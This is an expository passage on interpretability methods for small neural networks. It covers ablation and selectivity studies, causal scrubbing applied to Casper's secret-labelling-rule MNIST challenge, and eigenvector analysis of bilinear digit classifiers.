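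The largest of 365 changes will tend to look big partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues compared removing units with removing random directions in the same layer. Removing random directions did less damage to their worst-affected classes, so the result isn't just an effect of picking the maximum. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an audio model, where silencing units specific to certain musical genres changed the results for those genres more clearly than silencing random units did.

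Selectivity therefore helps predict which class will be damaged, though it is a poor guide to the total damage. The 38% figure means that the predictions were still wrong for most units, and according to a later review of the experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, the damaged class was not always the one to which the unit responded most.

### Changing selectivity during training

All these experiments damage a network after training has shaped it to work with every unit in place. They can show whether a trained network relies on its selective units, but not whether it had to develop them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed the second issue by adding a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

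loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalizes it. The α term does not apply to the output layer, whose units have to be selective for the network to classify anything.

With α at −1, the average selectivity of a convolutional network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, fell from 0.35 to 0.22, and its test accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. On CIFAR-10, a network could lose about 95% of its selectivity while its accuracy fell only two points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the lowest setting, and at the highest setting accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

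Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only shifted selectivity from single units to combinations of units, which the measure would not detect. They searched each layer for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too, except in the last layers before the output, where the penalty made little difference.

These results show that a convolutional network can classify images well with little class selectivity in its units. They don't contradict Zhou and colleagues, because a network may rely on selective units that a differently trained network could do without. The penalty's effect may also depend on when in training it is applied. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) finds that selectivity is important for learning during the first epochs (passes through the training data).

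The size of a unit's weights may also predict its importance. Zhou and colleagues found that it was related to both the overall damage from removing the unit and the damage to the worst-affected class. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) removed the 10% of units with the largest weights from two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing, and 20 epochs of retraining did not restore it. But in MNIST classifiers with about 50 hidden units and no regularization, Dixit and colleagues found almost no correlation between weight size and Shapley value. So for a small digit classifier, neither selectivity nor weight size is a safe substitute for removing the unit and measuring the effect.

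### Informative units that are not the most active

Researchers often describe a unit by finding or generating the input that activates it most. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that this can mislead, and give an example from Huszár. If a unit responds to images of random noise, the input generated to activate it most may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the noisy images that normally activate it.

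Picking the most active units for a class has a similar weakness. A unit that is strongly active for every goldfish helps distinguish goldfish from other things, but it can't show whether the network processes some goldfish differently from others. In *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) look for "critical" units using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In each layer, they want the smallest set of units whose activations carry as much information about the output as the whole layer's. Finding this set exactly is computationally impractical, so their method approximates it while controlling the proportion of chosen units that don't belong in it.

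Vu and colleagues tested the method on two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional classifier, that sorted MNIST digits into even and odd. One copy had first learned to recognize all ten digits, while the other started from random weights. The two copies gave similar answers and saliency maps. But in the copy that had first learned all ten digits, the activations of the critical units grouped the images by digit. The researchers clustered the even digits using ten critical units from one layer, and the clusters matched the original digits best when there were five, one for each even digit.

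The examples of critical units with low activation come from Inception-v3, a much larger network that classifies photographs. One unit was not among the most active for the class "goldfish", but it distinguished pictures of a single fish from pictures of a shoal, turning on for one group and off for the other. For the class "bee", a similar unit distinguished close-ups of a bee from pictures that were mostly flowers.

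Mutual information has the same limitation as a probe, since a unit can carry information that later layers don't use. The goldfish unit's activations differ between the two kinds of picture, but this doesn't show that the network needs the unit to recognize either kind. Vu and colleagues ran ablation tests on LeNet and found that, in most cases, their critical units affected accuracy more than units chosen by other methods. Those tests support the method in general, but testing the roles of the goldfish and bee units would require removing those specific units.

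### Reproducing a prediction with a few units

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) measures redundancy more directly, in a group of six language-model units involved in choosing "an" before a vowel. The researchers switched off nearly all the other units in the same layers and then tried all 64 subsets of the six. They measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Removing any single unit gave a divergence of only 0.06 or 0.07. Removing a particular pair gave 0.65, and removing a third unit as well gave 2.20. The paper calls this "redundant voting", in which the units contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

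In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and studied its circuits. Predicting the next word is also a kind of classification, with one class for each possible word or word fragment. Each of the model's five fully connected layers has 8,192 units, but the network is built to keep only the eight most active on at each position in the text. This makes the units more specialized. Automatically written descriptions of the units predicted with 87% accuracy whether a unit would be active, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

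For each of 16 sentence openings, Korznikov and colleagues searched for a small circuit of units responsible for the predicted word. They ran the same two tests as Arora and colleagues, zeroing either the units outside the circuit or the circuit itself, and measured how much of the word's probability remained. The table shows four of the circuits, each at the smallest size that preserved at least 95% of the probability.

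| Predicted word | Units in circuit | Probability left with only the circuit | Probability left without the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| table | 19 | 96% | 1% |
| eat | 11 | 96% | 20% |
| read | 10 | 96% | 60% |
| mirror | 3 | 96% | 91% |

The circuit for "table" passed both tests. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three units alone reproduced nearly all of the model's confidence in "mirror", but removing them barely changed that confidence. Even after the researchers enlarged this circuit to 20 units, removing it left 62.5% of the probability intact. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the model has redundant pathways to some words.

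Some of the alternative pathways may lie outside the tested units. The experiments left intact the model's attention layers, which carry information between words. These layers may have supplied much of the evidence for "mirror" in both tests, in which case the three units needed to add only a little. A fully connected digit classifier has no attention layers, so any alternative pathway must run through its other hidden units, and a researcher can look for it by removing those units too.

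## Recovering a secret labelling rule from a small image classifier

Ablation can show that an explanation of a trained network is incomplete, but rarely that it is right, because nobody knows exactly what the network has learned. In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set a challenge with a known answer. He invented a rule that put about half of the MNIST images in class 1 and the rest in class 0, trained a small convolutional network on those labels, and invited others to work out the rule from the network.

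Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn found the rule within three months. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, which Heimersheim posted as StefanHex (2023), describes how they found it and tested their explanation.

### A test with a known answer

Casper told contestants that the network was 95.58% accurate on test images and that one sentence could describe the rule. He also gave them an image of a handwritten 1 as a clue. They had the MNIST images but not his labels. To win, they had to give the rule and a justified explanation of how the network applied it.

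A known answer is valuable because wrong explanations can look convincing. Even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Casper adds in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that researchers too often pick networks and tasks that suit their methods. They could not do that here because he chose the network and task.

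The network had learned the rule imperfectly and misclassified about 4.4% of test images. Casper considered this part of the challenge, because networks in real use rarely learn a neat rule either.

### From convolutional layers to two logits

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, to every patch of the image, so it needs far fewer weights than a fully connected layer. For example, a 5-by-5 filter fits into a 28-by-28 image at 576 positions, so 25 weights and a bias produce 576 activations. A fully connected layer with 576 units would need 451,584 weights.

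Casper's network had two convolutional layers, each followed by pooling, which merges neighbouring activations to make the layer smaller. These layers turned the image into 400 numbers, which went to a fully connected layer of 200 units and then to two outputs. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked mostly in the 200-unit layer, where the methods for fully connected networks apply unchanged.

They started from the output. With only two classes, the answer depends on a single number, the logit difference:

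d = (logit for class 1) − (logit for class 0)

probability of class 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The network chooses class 1 when d is above zero. Each of the 200 units adds its activation times w₁ − w₀ to d, where w₁ and w₀ are its weights to the two outputs. For example, a unit with an activation of 3 and weights of 0.5 and 0.2 adds 0.9. The 200 weight differences define one direction in the layer, and changing the activations at right angles to it does not affect the answer.

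Heimersheim and Hobbhahn multiplied the weight differences by typical activations and found that every unit with a significant effect pushed towards class 1, though one would normally expect some units to favour each class. This suggested that class 0 was the default for images in which the network had detected nothing in particular.

### A V-shaped map of the layer

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used principal component analysis (PCA) to see how the images were arranged in the 200-unit layer. PCA projects the images onto the directions in which their activations vary most. The first component is the direction v, of length 1, that gives v · (a − ā) the largest variance, where a is the list of activations for an image and ā is the average list. Each later component is at right angles to the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variance as possible.

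Two components accounted for about 90% of the variance, so a two-dimensional plot of the layer lost little information. The images formed a V on this plot, with those the network put in class 0 at the corner and those it put in class 1 spread along the two arms. The first component measured position from one arm to the other, and the second measured distance from the corner. Neither component lined up with an arm, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used linear regression to fit a separate direction to each arm.

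A V is what one would expect if the network scored images on a single scale and put both extremes in class 1. No single threshold on such a scale can separate the classes, because class 0 lies in the middle. Suppose the score is s and the middle band runs from l to u. Two ReLU units can then fold the scale:

p = ReLU(s − u)

q = ReLU(l − s)

Images in the band have p and q both equal to 0, images above it lie along the p axis, and images below it lie along the q axis. A straight line can now separate the images in the band from the rest, as in the hidden layer of the hand-built XOR network.

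### Images that excite a unit

The map showed that there were two ways to be in class 1, but not what they were. To find out, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn generated images that maximized an activation. The usual procedure starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly uses the gradient to adjust the pixels so that the activation rises. Training uses the same calculation, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

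They first generated images for whole directions in the layer, including the logit difference, the principal components and the arms, but these images were unclear. Generating an image for each of the 200 units was more informative. Many of these images resembled either a striped 1 or the negative of a 1, with light and dark reversed. The units that produced them had the largest weights in the directions of the two arms. Those whose images looked like a 1 pointed along one arm, and those whose images looked like a negative pointed along the other.

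They then turned to the clue image, which was the furthest point on the map along the arm for 1s. They looked up the furthest image along the other arm, but it was an ordinary 0 and didn't help. Eventually they tried the negative of the clue, made by subtracting each pixel's brightness from 1, and it lay exactly in the direction of the other arm.

### The rule they found

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tried several formulas for similarity. They judged each one by how cleanly it separated the network's two classes and how closely it tracked the first principal component. Because the first principal component is a continuous quantity inside the network and not just a yes-or-no label, the second check let them see whether a small change to the formula was an improvement.

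The best formula multiplied the image by the clue, pixel by pixel, and added up the products, then subtracted the same sum for the negative. If xᵢ is a pixel of the image and cᵢ is the matching pixel of the clue, this is

Σ xᵢcᵢ − Σ xᵢ(1 − cᵢ) = 2 Σ xᵢ(cᵢ − 0.5)

They dropped the factor of 2 and used score = Σ xᵢ(cᵢ − 0.5). With x measured from 0 to 255 and c from 0 to 1, their rule puts an image in class 0 if its score is between −17,305 and −7,762, and in class 1 otherwise. Of the 60,000 images they scored, about 17,000 were in class 1 because they were similar to the clue, and about 14,000 because they were similar to its negative. The other 29,000 or so were in class 0. The rule matched 96.2% of the network's labels.

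"Similar" is used loosely here. The score is roughly half the amount of ink on the clue's strokes minus half the ink everywhere else. An image counts as similar to the negative if it has a lot of ink outside those strokes, as a bold 0 does, which probably explains the 0 at the end of that arm. An image can count as similar to the clue just by having little ink. A blank image scores 0, which is above −7,762, so the rule puts it in class 1. Only about 11% of MNIST images are 1s, so most of the 17,000 images in the group similar to the clue must be other digits.

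Casper confirmed the solution, although his rule used a different formula. He had measured each image's L1 distance from the clue, Σ|xᵢ − cᵢ|, which is the sum of the absolute differences in pixel brightness. Images at a small or large distance were in class 1, and images at a medium distance were in class 0.

A little algebra shows why the two formulas are nearly interchangeable. Put both images on a scale from 0 to 1. If at least one of the two pixels is fully black or fully white, then |xᵢ − cᵢ| = xᵢ + cᵢ − 2xᵢcᵢ. If that holds for every pixel,

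distance = Σ cᵢ − 2 Σ xᵢ(cᵢ − 0.5) = constant − 2 × score

A high score then means a small distance. The formulas disagree only at pixels that are grey in both images. If both pixels are 0.5, for instance, the true difference is 0 but the right-hand side gives 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so this has little effect.

### Setting units to zero and to their minimum

A rule that matches the network's labels could still be wrong about how the network produces them. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn claimed that 48 of the 200 units detected the clue, 31 detected its negative, and the other 121 had no useful function. They began testing this by setting the detectors to zero.

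Setting the negative detectors to zero gave a misleading result. It should have made class 1 less likely, but it moved almost all images into class 1. These units had activations below zero when they detected nothing, and they all pushed towards class 1, so raising them to zero increased the logit difference as if each had detected something.

They therefore set each unit to the lowest activation it had for any image in the dataset, which they took as its value when it detected nothing. They also divided the images into those more similar to the clue and those more similar to its negative. The table shows how well the network kept its original labels.

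| Units set to their minimum | Images more similar to the clue | Images more similar to the negative |
|---|---|---|
| 48 clue detectors | About 50% | Almost unchanged |
| 31 negative detectors | Almost unchanged | About 50% |
| Both groups | Large loss | Large loss |

A figure of 50% could result from random guessing or from the network now putting every image in class 0, since roughly half of the images were already there. The explanation predicts the second, because class 0 is the default when no detector is active.

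The minimum worked as a replacement value here because every important unit pushed the answer in the same direction and rested near the bottom of its range. In a network where some units rest in the middle of their range and carry information whether they rise or fall, the minimum would be as arbitrary as zero.

### Causal scrubbing

The final test used the method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which replaces a network's activations with activations from other inputs instead of a fixed value. A hypothesis about the network implies that certain inputs are equivalent for a given unit. If the hypothesis is right, swapping that unit's activation between equivalent inputs should not affect the output. The method makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, all at once, and measures how much of the network's behaviour remains.

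*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives an example. If the hypothesis is that a unit detects whether the input is even, the test can replace the unit's activation for one even input with its activation for any other even input.

The XOR network, whose output is h₁ − 2h₂, shows how the test rejects a wrong hypothesis. Suppose someone correctly proposes that h₁ counts the ones and h₂ detects whether both inputs are 1. For the input (0, 1), the test may replace h₁ with its value from (1, 0), which also has a single one, and h₂ with its value from any input other than (1, 1). The output is still 1, and it is also unchanged for the other inputs.

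Now suppose the proposal is that h₁ only detects whether the input contains at least one 1. Then (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equivalent for h₁, so the test may put the h₁ value from (1, 1), which is 2, into the run for (0, 1). This changes the output to 2. If each swap is equally likely, the output is right only two-thirds of the time, so the test exposes the error.

Redwood Research argues that, to test whether a unit matters, it is better to replace its activation with one borrowed from another input than with zero or an average. Later layers may depend on a unit's typical level of activation even if the unit carries no relevant information. Setting the unit to zero removes that level, and setting it to its average can produce a value that never occurs naturally. A borrowed activation has a normal value and only breaks the connection with the current input. *Causal Abstraction* (2023)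 notes that the swaps also apply to every part of the network, including connections inside the proposed circuit.

For Casper's network, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn divided the images into three regions by score and allowed the following replacements.

| Units | When the current image is in the unit's active region | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 48 clue detectors (active for high scores) | Activation from an image with a similar score | Activation from any image with a medium or low score |
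| 31 negative detectors (active for low scores) | Activation from an image with a similar score | Activation from any image with a medium or high score |
| 121 unused units | No active region | Activation from any image |

They varied how similar the scores had to be, from within 0.01% to within 10%. With all the replacements in place, the network gave 93% to 94% of images the same label as before, falling below 93% only when scores could differ by more than 1%.

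This slightly relaxes the original method, which allows swaps only between inputs with exactly the same value. That rule hardly works for a continuous score, because few images have identical scores. Redwood Research lists this as a limitation and had experimented with a more general version. The similarity threshold also affects how strong the test is. If it were so strict that only an image's own activations could replace those of an active detector, that part of the test would pass automatically. The result barely changed over a wide range of thresholds, which is reassuring.

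### How good is 94%?

Because the two classes are about equal in size, random labels would match the network's about half the time. On a scale where 0% is random and 100% is a perfect match, preserving 93.5% of labels scores 87%. Redwood Research used a similar scale, based on the network's loss, for a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. Redwood's most detailed hypothesis recovered 72% of the performance. For a small language model, a first hypothesis about how the model continues repeated sequences recovered 35%, and a much more elaborate one recovered 86%. Labels and losses aren't strictly comparable, but the explanation of Casper's network is clearly good by these standards. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a model's behaviour.

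The score does not prove that every detail is right. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two features that always occur together, and it distinguishes them poorly if they nearly always do. A distance and a weighted sum that put images in almost the same order would pass almost equally well, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn could not have determined from the test whether they had Casper's exact formula.

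*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes another problem, using artificial examples with known answers. Replacements can improve a model's results on some inputs and worsen them on others, so that the average loss stays the same and a wrong hypothesis passes. This is less of a worry here because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn counted each changed label against the explanation, even if the new label was correct.

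One of the method's developers later became much more pessimistic about it. He commented on the original post that he doubted anyone could produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy ones, and that his team had given up interpretability research partly because of low scores. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had worked reasonably well on toy models, and cited Casper's challenges as an example.

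### The labels left unexplained

The rule disagreed with the network on 3.8% of images, and scrubbing changed 6% to 7% of the labels. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn suggest that the disagreements with the rule are plausibly the network's own errors. Even Casper's true rule agreed with the network on only 95.6% of test images, so 96.2% is about as much as anyone could expect from a correct rule. (The two figures cover different sets of images, and the network had trained on many of those used for the second.)

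This is a good defence for the challenge, where the goal was to recover Casper's rule, but it is less satisfying as an explanation of the network. The network's errors are also part of what it computes, so a complete explanation would predict which images it gets wrong. Many of these images may have scores close to one of the two thresholds, where a small inaccuracy can change the label. The extra labels lost in scrubbing probably come from the simplified description of the units. Some of the 121 "unused" units may contribute a little, and the detectors may not be equally inactive for every image outside their active region.

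The explanation also starts quite late in the network. It describes what the 200 units detect and how they determine the answer, but not how the convolutional layers compute the similarity. This gap matters because a convolutional filter applies the same weights everywhere, while similarity to a particular image depends on where the ink is. The 200 units can recover position from the 400 numbers they receive, but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not trace how they do it.

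### How much the clue helped

Casper called the solution a clear win for mechanistic interpretability and found the causal scrubbing especially compelling. But he regretted giving the clue, because another person had used it to find the rule by trying inputs on the network, without looking inside it.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did look inside the network, but the clue helped them at a crucial step. The generated images suggested a 1 and a negative of a 1, while the final formula needed the pixels of a specific image. Casper was confident that they would have succeeded without the clue, and their map supports him. The clue was the furthest image along one arm of the map, so they could have found it by looking there. To find the other half of the rule, they would still have needed to think of taking a negative, since the furthest image along the other arm was an unhelpful 0. Later work also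 suggests that the clue was unnecessary, since Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) recovered essentially the same rule without it in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, though from a different kind of network.

### A rule the network had not learned

Casper set a second challenge at the same time, with a different outcome. He trained a one-layer transformer to sort pairs of whole numbers into two classes, using a rule that combined several inequalities with a remainder after division by 8. The transformer was 97.27% accurate on held-out pairs, slightly better than the image classifier on its test images.

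Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked out how the transformer assigned its labels but did not recover the rule. They argue in their account of this challenge, also titled *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, that finding the rule would be intractable because the transformer had never learned it. Casper accepted this as a solution, "just with an asterisk". To him, the transformer seemed to label each pair by interpolating from nearby pairs. He took this as a reason to doubt that networks generally learn compact programs for researchers to find, and to expect little from detailed explanations of larger networks on tasks not chosen for convenience.

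Two toy networks are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The rules also differed in how easily a network could represent them. The image rule is almost a weighted sum of pixels with two thresholds, which suits a layer of simple units. The number rule has many separate steps, and a smooth approximation can get most pairs right without following any of them. High accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether a network had learned the rule.

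Similar challenges continue on a small scale. Bau Lab was still publishing its *Mech Interp Puzzles* in 2026, each with a small network to reverse-engineer. One network counts the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. Contestants are told what the network was trained to do and only have to find its algorithm.

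## A digit classifier whose weights can be read directly

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn could describe the important units in Casper's network in a few words. In many networks, single units do not have such clear roles, so researchers need other parts to trace. They can look at the weights, but in a ReLU network a weight's effect depends on which units are on. Pearce and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a digit classifier whose hidden layer has no ReLUs. From the weights alone, they can calculate a single formula that gives a digit's score for any image.

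### Units that respond to several features

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features of the input. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions units in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice. One possible cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using small networks where each feature had its own direction in the layer.

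Suppose a layer has two units and has to record three features, A, B and C. Their directions can be 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a feature is present, the network adds that feature's direction to the layer's activations. These two units have no ReLU, so their activations can be negative. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the activations and the feature's direction, then applies a ReLU.

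| Features present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, the totals for B and C are −0.5, and the ReLU removes this interference by setting them to zero. When two features are present, their readings fall to half strength, and when all three are present, the readings are zero, so the arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together. The first unit responds to all three features and the second to B and C, so neither unit represents a single feature, although the layer as a whole can distinguish them.

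Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress 20 features into five dimensions and then reconstruct them. When every feature was always present, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks kept more of them, in overlapping directions. Networks without the final ReLU never kept more than five. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

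A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) fit into two units without interfering, yet each unit responds to both. With or without superposition, the directions are better parts to trace than the units, but researchers have to find them first. One way is to train sparse autoencoders on the activations that a dataset produces. As Pearce and colleagues point out, this shows which features are present but not how the weights compute them.

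### Multiplying two weighted sums

In a bilinear layer, each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the same inputs and multiplies them:

activation = (w · x)(u · x)

Here w and u are the unit's two lists of weights, and w · x is the sum of each weight times its input. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that such layers would be easier to interpret. These layers are a simpler version of the gated layers in many language models, which pass one of the two sums through a nonlinear function before multiplying the two together.

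A single unit in this layer can compute XOR because it multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. If both lists of weights are (1, −1), the activation is (x₁ − x₂)², which equals XOR for all four binary inputs. This formula is the same for every input, while the linear formula that a ReLU network applies can change from one input to another.

A class score adds up the hidden activations, each multiplied by an output weight p. If a numbers the hidden units, then

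score = Σₐ pₐ(wₐ · x)(uₐ · x) = Σᵢⱼ qᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where qᵢⱼ = Σₐ pₐwₐᵢuₐⱼ. The numbers qᵢⱼ form a square table, Q, with one entry for every pair of inputs. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, only the sum of qᵢⱼ and qⱼᵢ affects the score, so one can replace both by their average. This makes Q symmetric.

Different sets of hidden units can produce the same Q. One network might compute x₁x₂ with a single unit, and another might compute it with two, as (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4. Their traces differ, but both have a Q with 0.5 in the two off-diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere. As Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues explain in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026), two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric tables match, so Q depends only on the function the layer computes.

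### Splitting the score into patterns

For a layer with 512 inputs, Q has 262,144 entries, too many to read. Pearce and colleagues simplify it by finding its eigenvectors. Multiplying a list of numbers by a square table usually changes the list's direction. An eigenvector is a list v whose direction stays the same or reverses, so that

Qv = λv

for some number λ, the eigenvalue. A symmetric table with d rows always has d eigenvectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. Writing Q in terms of them removes all the products between different directions and leaves

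score = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ · x)²

For x₁x₂, the eigenvectors are (0.71, 0.71), with an eigenvalue of 0.5, and (0.71, −0.71), with an eigenvalue of −0.5.

| Input | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each term measures how well the input matches a pattern. A match counts for the class if the pattern's eigenvalue is positive and against it if the eigenvalue is negative. The match is squared, so an input that matches the negative of a pattern counts as much as one that matches the pattern itself. An input that overlaps both the positive and negative parts of a pattern scores little, because the two overlaps cancel before the squaring.

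The digit classifier passes the 784 pixels through a linear layer and then the bilinear layer to produce ten logits. Since the first layer is linear, each vᵢ · x is still a weighted sum of pixels, and its weights can be plotted as an image. For the digit 5, the two most important positive patterns respond to the horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom of the digit. The negative patterns are less intuitive. One responds to an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 would have a horizontal stroke.

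### The terms behind one answer

One can trace an image through this network by listing its terms for each class. The terms add up exactly to the logit, as the relevances in layer-wise relevance propagation do, but the patterns are the same for every image and only the strength of each match changes.

Pearce and colleagues work through two test images. The first is a badly drawn 5, which the network classified correctly. Its positive terms were about equal for 5, 6 and 8, because the image somewhat resembled all three. The negative terms decided the answer, because they lowered the logit for 5 much less than they lowered the others. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

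| Class | Sum of positive terms | Sum of negative terms | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.0 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 5.9 | −4.1 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 6.2 | −4.6 | 1.6 |

Someone who looked only at the evidence for each class would expect an 8.

The second image was a 2 that the network classified as a 7. It had a flat top stroke and a fairly steep diagonal stroke, which matched the main pattern for 7 better than the curved patterns for 2. The negative terms had little effect on this result.

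Pearce and colleagues concede that such explanations are generally harder for people to understand than those of other methods. Comparing two classes' lists of terms is also awkward, because the classes have different patterns. To explain why the model chose 7 and not 2, for example, one could subtract one class's Q from the other's and find the eigenvectors of the difference, which would split the gap between the two logits into a single list of terms.

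A single pattern can also be misleading. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier paper on the method, reports that the three images that most strongly activated the top positive pattern for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative pattern for 1 responds to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, so it probably cancels this false evidence for a 1.

### How many patterns matter, and how stable they are

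Most of the eigenvalues are close to zero. The earlier paper kept only ten of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. So one hundred patterns are enough for all ten digits, and even fewer account for most of the classifier's output.

The patterns are also similar in networks trained from different random starting weights. Pearce and colleagues found that the top eigenvectors from different runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on network size. The algebra doesn't guarantee this, because two networks may agree on digits but differ on images that look nothing like digits. Even networks that compute the same function can have different patterns, because their first linear layers may differ. In the earlier paper, networks with 30 dimensions instead of 300 had top patterns with similarities of only 0.5 to 0.6, though some of these still looked alike.

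Training conditions affect how clear the patterns are. When nothing was done to prevent overfitting, some patterns had large weights on pixels near the border, which are almost never inked. Adding random noise to the training images removed these weights and made the patterns look more like digits or strokes. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting by switching off random units during training, had little effect. Randomly shifting the digits by up to seven pixels produced several copies of the same pattern at different positions.

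Patterns can become clearer without becoming fewer. Measurements in the appendix of Pearce and colleagues' paper show that noise increased the number of important eigenvectors, although the main text says that noise reduces it. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, did reduce the number.

### The secret rule in one eigenvector

Casper's secret rule put an image in one class if it was close to a particular image of a 1 or to that image's negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on this task and decomposed the difference between its two logits into eigenvectors. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the rest were near zero. Its eigenvector was the 1 itself, with positive weights on the strokes and negative weights around them. The network squares the match between an image and this eigenvector, which explains why the 1 and its negative belong to the same class.

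The rule suits this kind of network remarkably well. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's version puts an image in class 0 if a weighted sum of its pixels, s, is between −17,305 and −7,762. The middle of that range is about −12,534, and both ends are about 4,772 away from it, so class 1 consists of the images for which

(s + 12,534)² > 4,772²

This is a single squared term compared with a constant. It also shows why the network needed biases, which Pearce and colleagues left out of their ordinary digit classifiers. Without biases, each squared term is smallest when the weighted sum is 0, and the network cannot move that minimum to −12,534.

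Two smaller eigenvectors seemed to fit peculiarities of the training images, and they disappeared with stronger measures against overfitting. Reading the main pattern required neither the dataset nor Casper's clue. But Pearce and colleagues already knew the answer, and they used their own network because the method does not work on Casper's. The result therefore shows that a rule of this form can be read from the weights of a suitable network, but not that the method would have solved the original challenge.

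### Masks built from the weights

If a pattern matters to the classifier, adding it to an image should change the output. Pearce and colleagues tested this with masks, which are sets of pixel changes that can be added to any image. They constructed the masks without running the network or using any training data.

The pattern itself makes a poor mask because patterns overlap. Suppose two patterns are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding the first to an image raises the image's match with the first by 1, but also with the second by 0.6. The mask (1, −0.75) raises the first match by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. Pearce and colleagues made their masks in the same way, using the top ten positive patterns. The mask for one of the patterns for 3 no longer looked like a 3.

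Adding masks for 3 lowered the network's accuracy and made it label more of the other digits as 3s. The same masks with their pixels shuffled had a much smaller effect, so the arrangement of the pixels mattered, not just the number changed and the size of the changes. For a network trained without noise, Pearce and colleagues made a mask using only border pixels that fewer than 1% of images use. This mask also caused errors, confirming that the odd border weights were a real weakness.

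These experiments provide causal evidence, although part of the result follows from the formula. The formula determines how much a mask changes its own term, but experiments on real digits are needed to show whether that change outweighs the other terms and the other classes.

### Networks with more layers

The ten classes provide natural output directions for the last layer, but earlier layers have no equivalent. The 2024 paper used each eigenvector of the second layer as an output direction for the first. With 300 dimensions, this gives 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, and each additional layer multiplies that number by 300. The analysis of a two-layer MNIST network remained manageable because usually only one positive and one negative second-layer eigenvector stood out for each digit.

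For language models, Pearce and colleagues took the output directions from sparse autoencoders. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one direction becomes active after words like "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. An approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the direction's actual activation. Because the autoencoder needs a dataset, this analysis no longer uses the weights alone.

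Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, simplify each layer while taking the whole network into account. They applied their method to a classifier with three bilinear layers that identified digits in photographs of house numbers with about 85% accuracy. They could remove about 70% of its internal dimensions without lowering accuracy. The first two layers were almost linear, so the researchers could trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like digits. In one example, a 3 strongly matched a pattern for 9, but many small negative terms lowered the logit for 9 until it was slightly below the logit for 3. Tracing eigenvectors back to the pixels this way depends on the early layers being nearly linear, which may not be true of other deep networks.

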